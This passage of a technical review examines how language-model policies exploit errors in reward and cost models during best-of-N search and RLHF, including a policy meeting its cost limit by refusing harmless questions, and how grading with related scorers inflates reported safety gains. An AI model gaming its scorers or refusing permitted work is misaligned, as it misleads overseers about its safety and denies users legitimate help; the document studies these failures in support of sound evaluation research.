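where β sets the degree of caution and the algorithm chooses c so that the weights average 1. It picks a response by lottery with these weights. For four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β at 1, c is 2/3 and the chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-N would always return the response with a reward of 3. The clipped range divided by β, plus 1, is an upper limit on C.

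In the simulation, this method kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N when β was 1. The theoretical limit for those settings is about 34%, so the guarantee is loose. Reducing β to 0.02 made the selection more aggressive, and the unsafe share at N = 8,192 rose to 15.2%.

The method reduces the effect of N but can't lower κ, because it cannot distinguish safe accepted responses from unsafe ones. When the reward model is good at ranking safe responses above unsafe ones, the method can return more unsafe answers than best-of-N. With the Skywork reward model at N = 256, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N.

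### Exploitation by refusal

Optimising for low cost can also favour unhelpful answers. A cost model may give a refusal a lower cost than a useful answer, even when the question is harmless. If λ is high enough, the refusal then gets a higher overall score than the useful answer, as in the earlier example with four responses.

Safe RLHF uses the same λ for every prompt, so harmful answers to dangerous requests can raise λ far enough that refusals score higher than answers on harmless ones. Those refusals also lower the average cost, so a policy could meet its cost limit partly by refusing harmless questions while still giving some harmful answers elsewhere. The penalty that Pandit and colleagues apply to individual responses avoids this because it gives no credit for a cost below the limit.

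A hand-written reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how easily such an incentive arises. The reward depends on a risk label for each prompt and on whether the response contains a refusal:

| Type of prompt | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Refusing an ambiguous prompt scores 1.5 points more than answering it, however good the answer is. The penalties for other prompts are also uneven, so a model that can't tell whether a prompt is risky or harmless gets a higher expected reward by refusing whenever the chance of risk exceeds one in three. A revised reward gives −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous prompt and adds points for covering the content of a reference answer, which removes the advantage of refusing ambiguous prompts.

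*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) defines the safety score for a final answer as 1 minus the highest harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. A bare refusal should therefore score near the maximum on every prompt. To prevent a collapse into strict refusals, Kim and Kumar also train on harmless prompts, where a reward model and GPT-5-mini score only helpfulness. They report that safety training in general often increases refusals of harmless requests.

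This evidence is indirect, because neither paper tests a cost model trained on human comparisons. The closest result for such a model comes from the token-level method ARGS. When it steered Beaver by cost alone, nearly all responses stayed within the safety budget, but the average reward fell almost to zero and the text was often broken. A cost model can therefore assign low costs to useless responses other than refusals. It may also err in the other direction, as when the Safe RLHF cost model classified plain refusals as harmful. A developer can detect that a policy has become unhelpful only by testing it on harmless requests and scoring whether it answers them.

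### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates a response, another may not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only its order and the random starting values of the last layer. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 4.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher average, 1.64 to 1.50, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 0.9, and by the average minus half the variance, 1.50 to 0.94.

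When a quarter of the labels were flipped, ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-N by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Without label noise, the improvement was about 30%. Best-of-N showed no overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples when it ranked outputs by the ensemble's lowest score or by its average score with a variance penalty. Ranking by the plain average did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

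With PPO, the two cautious combinations only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

This method requires training five reward models and scoring every response with each of them. That takes less compute than pretraining a larger reward model, and the gains persisted with larger models or more data. But models trained on the same labels can share the same mistakes, and taking the lowest score does not correct a mistake that all five make.

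The equivalent for safety would be to take the highest cost from several cost models, so that a response passes only if all of them accept it. If each of five models falsely accepted 10% of harmful responses, the ensemble would accept one in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if their mistakes were identical. It would also reject more safe responses. Coste and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether cost models' mistakes are closer to independent or identical.

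### Pessimism towards unusual responses

Reward models are less reliable on responses unlike their training data, so a system can lower the scores of such responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary responses. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

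The team tested the method on reasoning problems with known answers, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a public reward model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test set | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
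| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked best. The reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that even the combined score fell 7.5 points from its peak.

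In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th and, for another problem, raised a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The wrong solution also ignored the required answer format, while the correct one followed it, so part of the improvement may come from a preference for familiar formatting.

Training the small network requires prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes roughly as much computation as the reward score. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they did not test this, and typical responses aren't necessarily safe. A network trained on the ordinary responses of a model like Alpaca-7B, which often complies with dangerous requests, would treat harmful answers as typical and might penalise an unusually careful one.

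*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies the same principle during training. It trains the reward model to give lower scores to responses that a policy would select for their high reward, so that the model is less likely to overrate the responses that optimisation favours.

### Limits on N and on drift

The easiest remedy is to optimise less. In the extreme case, reducing N from 64 to 4 lowers the chance of returning a false acceptance from 96% to 19%. But it also loses most of the gain from selection when the reward model is good.

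A KL penalty limits optimisation in training, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* notes that reward hacking still occurs under KL penalties.

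Yu and colleagues argue that limits on drift from the starting model are too conservative when they treat all departures alike. A response can differ from the starting model's usual output because it is better, and such a limit discourages it as much as a response that exploits the scorer's errors.

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), which gives a rough estimate of the limit. Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If comparisons on one prompt gave the scorer no information about the others, pM would be 300 and the budget about 5.7, which best-of-N reaches at about 800 samples. The true limit could be well above or below that, because the theory specifies how the budget should grow but not its exact size.

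A policy can move further from its starting point if the reward model is retrained on fresh labels. Gao and colleagues estimate that if a developer splits a given distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. Three stages, the number of rounds in Safe RLHF, would add about 1.1βd. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Retraining corrects errors that appear when the policy leaves the range of the old data, but it does not change the loss from ordinary noise.

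None of these limits is calibrated for safety. A developer who chooses N by measuring true helpfulness may pick a value at which false acceptances are already common. In experiments by Wachi and colleagues, choosing from 256 samples instead of taking a single one made the output less safe when the Safe RLHF reward model ranked them, but safer when Skywork did. To find the right N for a given pair of scorers, the developer would need independent safety judgements of the responses chosen at several values of N.

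## Grading a model with the scorers it was optimised against

When a scorer selects a response and then grades it, the errors that helped the response get selected also raise its grade. This inflation is easy to calculate in the simple case from the previous section, where a score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

### How much the score overstates the gain

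Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), and the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.50 points above the mean. As in the earlier example with 20 responses, half of this is error, so the winner's true quality is 1.25 points above the mean on average.

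Now let a second scorer, with errors of the same size, grade the winners. If ρ is the correlation between its errors and those of the first scorer, its average report is

reported gain = 1.25 · (1 + ρ)

| Grader | ρ | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer that made the selection | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| A scorer with related errors | 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| An independent scorer | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

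The independent scorer is just as inaccurate on individual responses, but its errors average out because they are unrelated to the selection. The related scorer's errors don't average out, so testing on more prompts only makes the figure of 1.87 more precise. Averaging ten graders still gives 1.87 if each one's errors correlate at 0.5 with those of the selecting scorer.

Inflation can also reverse a comparison. Suppose another method, which never used the first scorer, raises true quality by 1.5 points, more than best-of-16 does. The first scorer still ranks it lower, at 1.5 against 2.50 for best-of-16. The related scorer also gets the order wrong, with 1.5 against 1.87. Only a grader with ρ below 0.2 ranks the two methods correctly.

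Developers can't find ρ just by checking how well two scorers agree on ordinary responses. In this example, two scorers' scores correlate at 0.5 if their errors are independent and at 0.75 if ρ is 0.5. But scores with independent errors would also correlate at 0.75 if those errors were smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Two scorers can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistakes, and developers need an outside judgement of the same responses to find out which.

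### Metric interference in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have measured the effect, because they have many automatic quality metrics and test sets with human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct if developers use the metric to choose among the system's outputs at inference time, as in best-of-N. It is indirect if the metric affects the model's weights, through tuning or the choice of training data. Training a policy against a reward model and a cost model, then evaluating it with the same models, is therefore indirect interference.

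To test the indirect kind, they trained versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on sets of 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked one set at random and filled each of the others with the examples that a particular metric scored highest. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation. Higher scores are better for CometKiwi and xCOMET, and lower scores are better for MetricX.

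| How the training examples were chosen | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| By CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| By xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| By MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

All three metrics gave every filtered model a better score than the random one, so filtering probably helped. But each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected, so the table can't show which filter is best.

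To study direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples several translations, uses a metric to compare each one with the others, and returns the one with the highest average score. They sampled 20 translations per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and compared the chosen translations with those from greedy decoding. On one language pair, choosing with COMET raised the average COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered the score on BLEURT, another neural metric, from 72.89 to 72.55. Choosing with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score to 74.33 and lowered the COMET score to 87.06. On the other three language pairs they tested, the neural metrics agreed with one another.

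Agreement between averages can hide distortion in individual scores. The researchers first looked at an improvement made without COMET, replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF, a simple metric that counts matching strings of characters, agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of translations. When COMET was used to select the smaller model's outputs, the two metrics agreed for about 63%, and for roughly a third of translations COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 points on COMET. According to a published conversion, a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system 95% of the time.

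chrF is crude, so the disagreement might have been its fault. But Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. They also found that selection by BLEURT inflated individual COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selection by COMET did. COMET and BLEURT correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, the figure that the example above gives for scorers whose errors are related.

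### What human raters made of the selected translations

An earlier experiment tested whether a different metric is a safe substitute for human ratings. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, took 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and tried many metrics as the selector. The table shows what happened when MetricX made the selection:

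| Metric used as grader | Greedy decoding | Selected by MetricX | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 1.58 | 0.66 | Lower |
| MetricX-QE (a close relative) | 1.16 | 0.56 | Lower |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | Higher |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | Higher |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | Higher |

Predicted errors fell by about half on MetricX-QE, which scores a translation without a reference translation. A developer who used it to check the first scorer's result would have seen strong confirmation.

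Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. In their ratings, translations selected by a single metric did no better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the selected translations may have been fluent but inaccurate. An ensemble that chose the translation with the best average rank across several metrics did beat greedy decoding (p < 0.001).

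Selection by one metric may still help. Kovacs and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the selected translations. But their own result shows that two neural metrics can both show a large improvement that people don't see.

A developer who has only automatic metrics can try to correct the inflated score. Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which predicts the interfering metric's score from the scores of many other metrics. It is trained on translations by systems that the interfering metric did not influence, where the usual relationship between the metrics still holds. For a system that the metric did influence, the prediction replaces the metric's own score. The researchers report that, on a public test set with human ratings, MintAdjust ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics did for most language pairs.

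The prediction is more accurate with more independent scorers. In the example with 16 responses, a prediction based on one independent scorer would average only 0.62, because a single noisy score justifies only a cautious prediction. With nine, it would average 1.12, close to the true 1.25. If the other scorers share the first scorer's errors, the prediction will contain those errors too.

### How far the comparison extends to safety

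Translation metrics, reward models and cost models are all networks trained on human judgements, and their training data often overlap. Picking the highest-scoring translation with a metric that needs no reference translation is also the same procedure as best-of-N, so there is good reason to expect similar score inflation in translation and language-model safety.

The size of the effect may differ between translation and safety, though. A source text largely determines what a correct translation must say, while annotators often disagree about which of two answers is more harmful. Translation also has metrics like chrF, which isn't trained on human ratings and so can't share a neural metric's training errors. Harm has no good equivalent, since counting alarming words would flag many safe answers.

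Pombal and colleagues found weaker effects from indirect interference than from direct interference, but they tested only the filtering of training data. Safe RLHF repeatedly adjusts the policy to the scorers' output, which is much stronger pressure than filtering. Their result therefore doesn't show that training against a cost model distorts its scores less than search does.

Safety results are also usually pass rates instead of average scores. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 200 of them harmful, and a cost model misclassifies 15% of the safe responses and 15% of the harmful ones. If the system returns only the responses that pass, it returns 680 safe ones and 30 harmful ones, so 4.2% of its output is harmful. Grading that output with the same cost model would give a harmful rate of 0%, because every response in it has already passed.

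An independent classifier with the same error rate would flag 17.96% of the output, mostly safe responses. That is far too high, but a developer who knows the classifier's error rates can correct it:

(0.1796 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.15) = 0.042

This recovers the true figure. But if the classifier shares some of the cost model's blind spots, it will miss more of the 30 harmful responses than its usual error rate suggests. If it misses half of them, it flags 16.5% of the output and the corrected figure is 2.1%, half the true rate. The developer could not detect this error from the classifier's results.

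### Safe RLHF's unified graders

Dai and colleagues avoided the worst case by grading with separate unified reward and cost models, trained on equal amounts of preference data from each round. They kept these models out of policy training mainly because the data arrived one round at a time and each round's red-teaming needed an intermediate policy to attack.

These graders still closely resemble the scorers used in training. Both started from the same LLaMA-7B network, used the same loss functions, and learned from labels produced by the same annotation project under the same guidelines. The graders' training data came from the datasets used to train each round's scorers. The graders differ from those scorers in the mix of examples and in the random parts of training.

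The unified graders' independence also varies from one policy to another. In each round, annotators labelled responses from the latest policy, so the unified graders learned from labels on the output of Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. If Beaver-v1 had learned to exploit a fault in the first cost model, annotators could have marked the resulting responses as harmful in the second round, and the unified cost model could have learned from those labels. No later round collected labels on Beaver-v3's responses, so the unified graders lack this possible correction for the final model, whose results matter most.

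In the researchers' plots, the unified cost model placed Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly on either side of zero, which fits the human labels, where 53.08% were marked harmful. But Alpaca-7B had not been trained against any of these cost models, so the match is little evidence of how well the unified cost model judges a policy that was. In the plots for the three Beaver models, responses move first towards lower cost and then, in the last round, towards higher reward.

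The human and GPT-4 comparisons are stronger evidence. Both showed large gains in helpfulness and harmlessness, so the improvement can't be just an artefact of the cost models. The helpfulness gain was larger in the human comparison than in the GPT-4 one, but the harmlessness gain was smaller. If the human evaluators shared the preferences that the reward model had learned from annotators, that could explain the larger helpfulness gain, but one would then expect a larger harmlessness gain too.

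Humans also measured the fall in harmful responses to 2.45%, but this measurement is not fully independent because the project's own crowdworkers supplied the labels. If the guidelines left out a kind of harm, it was missing from both the cost model's training and the evaluation.

### InferenceGuard's cost model in three roles

InferenceGuard steers a response block by block within a cost budget. Ji and colleagues report using the same reward model and cost model to train the critic, guide the search and evaluate the output. The reward model is a public checkpoint from the ARGS project. They identify the cost model only by the Safe RLHF code repository, so it is unclear which of that project's cost models they used.

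| Use | Reward model | Cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Training Beaver-v3, one of the two policies | Safe RLHF, third round | Safe RLHF, third round |
| Training the InferenceGuard critic | ARGS checkpoint | Safe RLHF, exact checkpoint not named |
| Guiding the search | ARGS checkpoint | The same |
| Grading the responses | ARGS checkpoint | The same |

The reward model that graded Beaver-v3 was therefore not used to train it. The cost model may be the one used in the third round of training, or a related model with much of the same data and design. Either way, the Beaver results combine indirect interference from training with direct interference from search. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, so only the search could distort its results.

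Without steering, 29.47% of Alpaca's responses stayed within the budget. The cost model is an imperfect judge of safety, but these responses weren't selected using its scores. The 91.04% with InferenceGuard measures how often the search found a response that the cost model would pass. This is good evidence that the search works as an optimiser, but it doesn't show how many of the passing responses were safe. The same is true of the 100% for Beaver.

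The comparison was fair in the sense that the competing methods used the same cost model, but a stronger search gains more from the scorer's errors as well as from real differences in safety. In the example at the start of this section, going from 16 candidates to 200 raises the reported gain from 2.50 to 3.88 and the true gain from 1.25 to 1.94. The larger search is still correctly ranked first, but its apparent lead is twice its real one. If the scorer makes larger errors on harmful responses than on safe ones, the order could be wrong too.

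The paper also prints eight responses from InferenceGuard, all of which refuse, warn the user or change the subject. They show that the method can produce safe answers, but the researchers chose the examples, and eight are too few to estimate a failure rate. When ARGS steered by cost alone, it produced broken text that passed the cost model, and only the low rewards exposed the problem. The scores would not have revealed a harmful response that scored well on both models.

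### Why LARA's λ mattered to one grader and not the other

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* used different networks for selection and grading. Changing λ made a clear difference to the best-of-20 responses when the unified Safe RLHF graders scored them, but hardly any when GPT-4o-mini did.

GPT-4o-mini rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Its ratings put the methods in broadly the same order as the unified graders' scores, but differed from those scores on the setting that LARA is designed to calibrate.

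To explain this, the researchers calculated the correlation between each grader's helpfulness and harmlessness scores across all methods and values of λ. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the unified graders. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini mostly rates a single overall quality. If a grader bases both ratings on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness, neither rating will change when a higher λ makes an answer one point more harmless and one point less helpful. The researchers therefore recommend the unified graders for measuring the trade-off and treat GPT-4o-mini's ratings as a secondary check on general quality.

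This is a plausible explanation, but the two correlations don't show which grader is more accurate. The annotators behind the unified graders ignored harm when judging helpfulness, so they would count clear bomb-making instructions as very helpful. A judge who considers such instructions unhelpful will give helpfulness and harm ratings that are more closely related, without making any mistake.

GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve when the token-level methods used larger values of λ, which fits the explanation less well. The ratings could therefore reflect a change in harmlessness from λ, at least if the change was large enough.

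A rival explanation is that the unified graders share errors with the scorers that made the selection. LARA's scorers were trained on data from BeaverTails, the companion project to Safe RLHF, and many of the Safe RLHF prompts also came from BeaverTails. The graders may even have been trained on some of LARA's test prompts. If the selecting cost model rates a certain style of answer as safer than it is, the unified cost model may well do the same, and the responses would then appear to become safer as λ rises.

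In the original example, shared errors are too small to account for the difference, because a related grader with ρ = 0.5 shows only 1.5 times the true gain. But they could have a larger effect here, because 20 responses by the same model to the same prompt may differ little in harm. If the errors' standard deviation is twice that of the true differences, only a fifth of the gain in score is real. A related grader would show three fifths of the gain in score, which is three times the true gain.

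The true effect may be small, since LARA's own cost model shows the calibrated λ lowering Llama's average cost by only about 0.6 points. A change of that size might produce clearly better scores from a grader trained on the same labels but hardly change the scores from an outside judge that uses a coarse ten-point scale.

Both explanations may be partly right. The experiment can't separate them because the two graders differ in training data, definition of helpfulness and scale. Human ratings of the responses chosen at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0 would help, provided the raters had not worked under the BeaverTails guidelines.

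### Human raters and language-model judges

Human evaluation provides a check that no second cost model can, because people don't share a network's accidental faults. If a cost model gives a response a low score because it opens with a certain phrase, a careful reader won't make the same mistake. But a cost model also learns the mistakes in its labels, and people who follow the same guidelines as the labellers can repeat them.

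In the best-of-16 calculation, suppose half of the variance in the scorer's error comes from systematic mistakes by annotators and half from faults in the network. Human graders who share the annotators' mistakes but not the network's faults would report an average gain of 1.87, the same as the related scorer in the table, so their ratings would remove only half of the inflation.

Some of these mistakes come from the rating task itself. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle to understand helpfulness and harmlessness as separate questions, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. They accepted batches at 90% agreement with the research team, partly because requiring 100% might have added the team's own biases. In translation, raters are less likely to be swayed by smooth writing if they mark each error and say whether it concerns fluency or accuracy. Kovacs and colleagues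 used this method and had the same person rate every version of a passage, so that a strict rater couldn't put one system at a disadvantage.

A language-model judge from another developer did not learn from the cost model's labels, and it can grade thousands of responses. But it has biases that a search can exploit once the judge is used to select responses. Pombal and colleagues tested this with the judges Prometheus 2 and InstructScore on Chinese-to-English translations. Higher is better in every column, including InstructScore's negative scores.

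| Translations selected by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

When a judge made the selection, its own score rose sharply. The other judge's score also rose a little, while COMET and chrF fell. The two judges may share a bias, or their scores may reflect a real improvement that the older metrics don't measure. This part of the experiment had no human ratings to show which explanation is right, but it shows that a second judge can support a gain that other kinds of metric contradict.

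A judge can also be related to the policy rather than to the scorer. Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Verga and colleagues, for the finding that language-model judges tend to favour output from their own model family. That bias probably had little effect in the experiments above, where OpenAI models judged policies built on LLaMA, Llama and Qwen. It would matter more if a developer used its current model to judge the next one, since both probably learned from much of the same data. The judge might then accept the harmful answers that the new model tends to write. However, the 2024 results concern a preference for familiar output and don't measure how often a related judge misses harm.

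## Using one scorer at every stage, or separate ones

Shared errors are one reason to use different scorers at different stages. Another is that training, search and evaluation have different requirements, so a scorer that does well at one stage may do badly at another.

### What each stage needs from a scorer

In training, a scorer has to judge responses that no annotator has seen, because annotators label responses from the current policy and every update then changes what the policy produces. The size of the gaps between scores also matters. If all of a reward model's scores fell between 1.00 and 1.01, it could rank every pair correctly and still barely change the policy, because the KL penalty would outweigh such small differences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of a reward model's scores on the policy's own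 responses affects how well training works.

Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, not on the size of the gaps between scores, so a scorer could misorder the worst 15 of 20 candidates among themselves without changing the result. But the candidates all come from one policy answering one prompt, so the best few may differ only slightly. A search that builds a response block by block also needs sensible scores for partial responses.

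Evaluation can tolerate more noise in individual scores, because unrelated errors average out over thousands of responses, but it can't tolerate scores that are consistently too high or too low. A developer who reports that 3% of a model's responses are harmful needs a cost model whose zero point correctly separates harmful responses from harmless ones, and whose errors are unrelated to those of the scorers used in training or search.

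| Stage | What the scorer reads | What it must get right | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Responses from a policy that keeps changing | Order and spacing of scores, including on unfamiliar text | Overrating a style that the policy can learn |
| Search | Several candidates for one prompt, sometimes unfinished | Which candidate is best | Overrating a single candidate |
| Evaluation | Finished responses from one or more policies | The share of harmful responses, or the average quality | Repeating the mistakes of an earlier scorer |

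### Whether accuracy carries over

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimised a policy against each model, using best-of-N or PPO, and calculated how much of the possible gain each proxy delivered:

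share of gain = (gold score with the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − starting gold score)

If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score by 4 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 3, the proxy yields 75% of the gold model's gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, and a better one for search than for training. However, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

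Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-N when the test pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO when they compared excellent responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because PPO optimises harder and so moves the policy into the high-scoring region, where the proxy and the gold model must still agree.

Calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best-of-N results and 0.06 with the PPO results. A developer who needs trustworthy probabilities for evaluation therefore has to test calibration separately, because good results in search or training don't show that a model is well calibrated.

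Accuracy is only a partial guide to how much of a gain in score is real. If a score is true quality plus an independent error of equal spread, as in the earlier examples, the scorer ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and half of any gain in score is real. Wen and colleagues derived the general relationship between accuracy and real gain under these assumptions, but some of their reward models did not fit it well. As best-of-N selected more strongly, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even though some proxies in the two groups had similar accuracy. Randomly flipped labels are also a mild test, because real annotators make systematic mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

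Malik and colleagues used a larger set of reward models to compare search and training. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including safety. In five of the areas, the scorer must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. They also used each of 113 scorers to choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

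They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version, so once a reward model met a modest standard, extra accuracy improved the policy little. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which could hide differences in how soon overoptimisation began.

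Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They had a different starting model from the policy, or their preference data covered a different mix of prompts. The starting model mattered more, and even a small difference could hurt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same base model, but a reward model built on the first worked poorly for training the second. Changing the weight on the KL penalty did not solve the problem.

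Two earlier benchmarks fit this pattern. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better best-of-N results on code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. A developer can therefore choose a scorer for search largely by its benchmark score, but a scorer for training needs a trial run with the policy it will train. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the finished scorer.

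None of the seven best-of-16 tests measured harm, so the 0.87 may not hold for cost models. Wen and colleagues did look at safety prompts separately, and found that accuracy on those prompts had a correlation of 0.69 with the best-of-N results on safety prompts and 0.53 with the PPO results, close to the overall pattern.

### Searching with the scorer that trained the policy

Suppose a policy produces 200 harmful responses in every 1,000. The cost model detects 170 of them and misses the other 30, which are of kinds it never learned to detect. Training against this cost model removes nine tenths of the harmful responses it detects but none of those it misses, leaving 17 that it detects and 30 that it misses.

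A filter at the search stage now has fewer harmful responses left to catch. The table compares the original cost model with an independent one that also misses 15% of harmful responses, but whose misses are unrelated to the original's.

| Policy | Harmful responses per 1,000 | Left after filtering with the original cost model | Left after filtering with the independent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 30 | 30 |
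| After training | 47 | 30 | 7 |

The original cost model, unchanged, catches 85% of the harm before the language model is trained with it and 36% afterwards. Training and filtering with the same cost model leaves as many harmful responses as filtering alone, but with both, the system rejects far fewer responses.

Real training would probably change the number of missed responses from 30. Some would disappear if the policy learned to refuse a whole topic. But the number could also rise, because a harmful answer that the cost model misses keeps its full helpfulness reward and receives no penalty.

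Ordinary noise is a smaller problem than blind spots. In theory, training gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(s/β), where s is the combined score. If search then tilts the trained policy by the same score with the same β, the result is proportional to

π_ref · exp(s/β) · exp(s/β) = π_ref · exp(2s/β)

Training alone would have produced this policy with half the β. Searching with the training scorer therefore optimises harder against that scorer and moves the system further along the same overoptimisation curve. With a second scorer s₂ at the search stage, the exponent becomes (s + s₂)/β, which amounts to optimising against an ensemble of the two.

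Take β as 1, and let true quality and each scorer's error vary independently with a standard deviation of 1:

| Scorers | Gain in true quality | Gain reported by the training scorer | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer for both stages | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| An independent scorer for search | 2 | 3 | 3 |

True quality rises by the same amount either way. Using an independent scorer results in a quarter less drift and less exaggeration, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the difference between 30 and 7 in the filtering example. The benefit of a second scorer therefore depends on whether the first one's errors are mostly random or mostly blind spots.

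The best-of-10 experiment by Pandit and colleagues nearly tests this, but search seemed to add little safety to either policy, and the sample was too small to show why. A proper test would search one trained policy's output twice, once with the training cost model and once with an independent cost model of equal accuracy, and have people judge both sets of results.

### STAIR: one set of search trees for training and search

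In *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training and search share even more than a scorer. The system teaches a language model to reason about the risks of a request before it answers. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nearly 20,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model then generated its own training data through Monte Carlo tree search.

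In each search tree, the prompt is the root and each branch adds a reasoning step. The search runs 200 times per prompt and tries four possible next steps wherever it expands the tree. When a path reaches a final answer, the language model itself rates that answer's helpfulness (H) from 1 to 5 and labels it safe or unsafe (S). The system rescales both ratings to run from −1 to 1 and combines them:

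R = S · H + 2S

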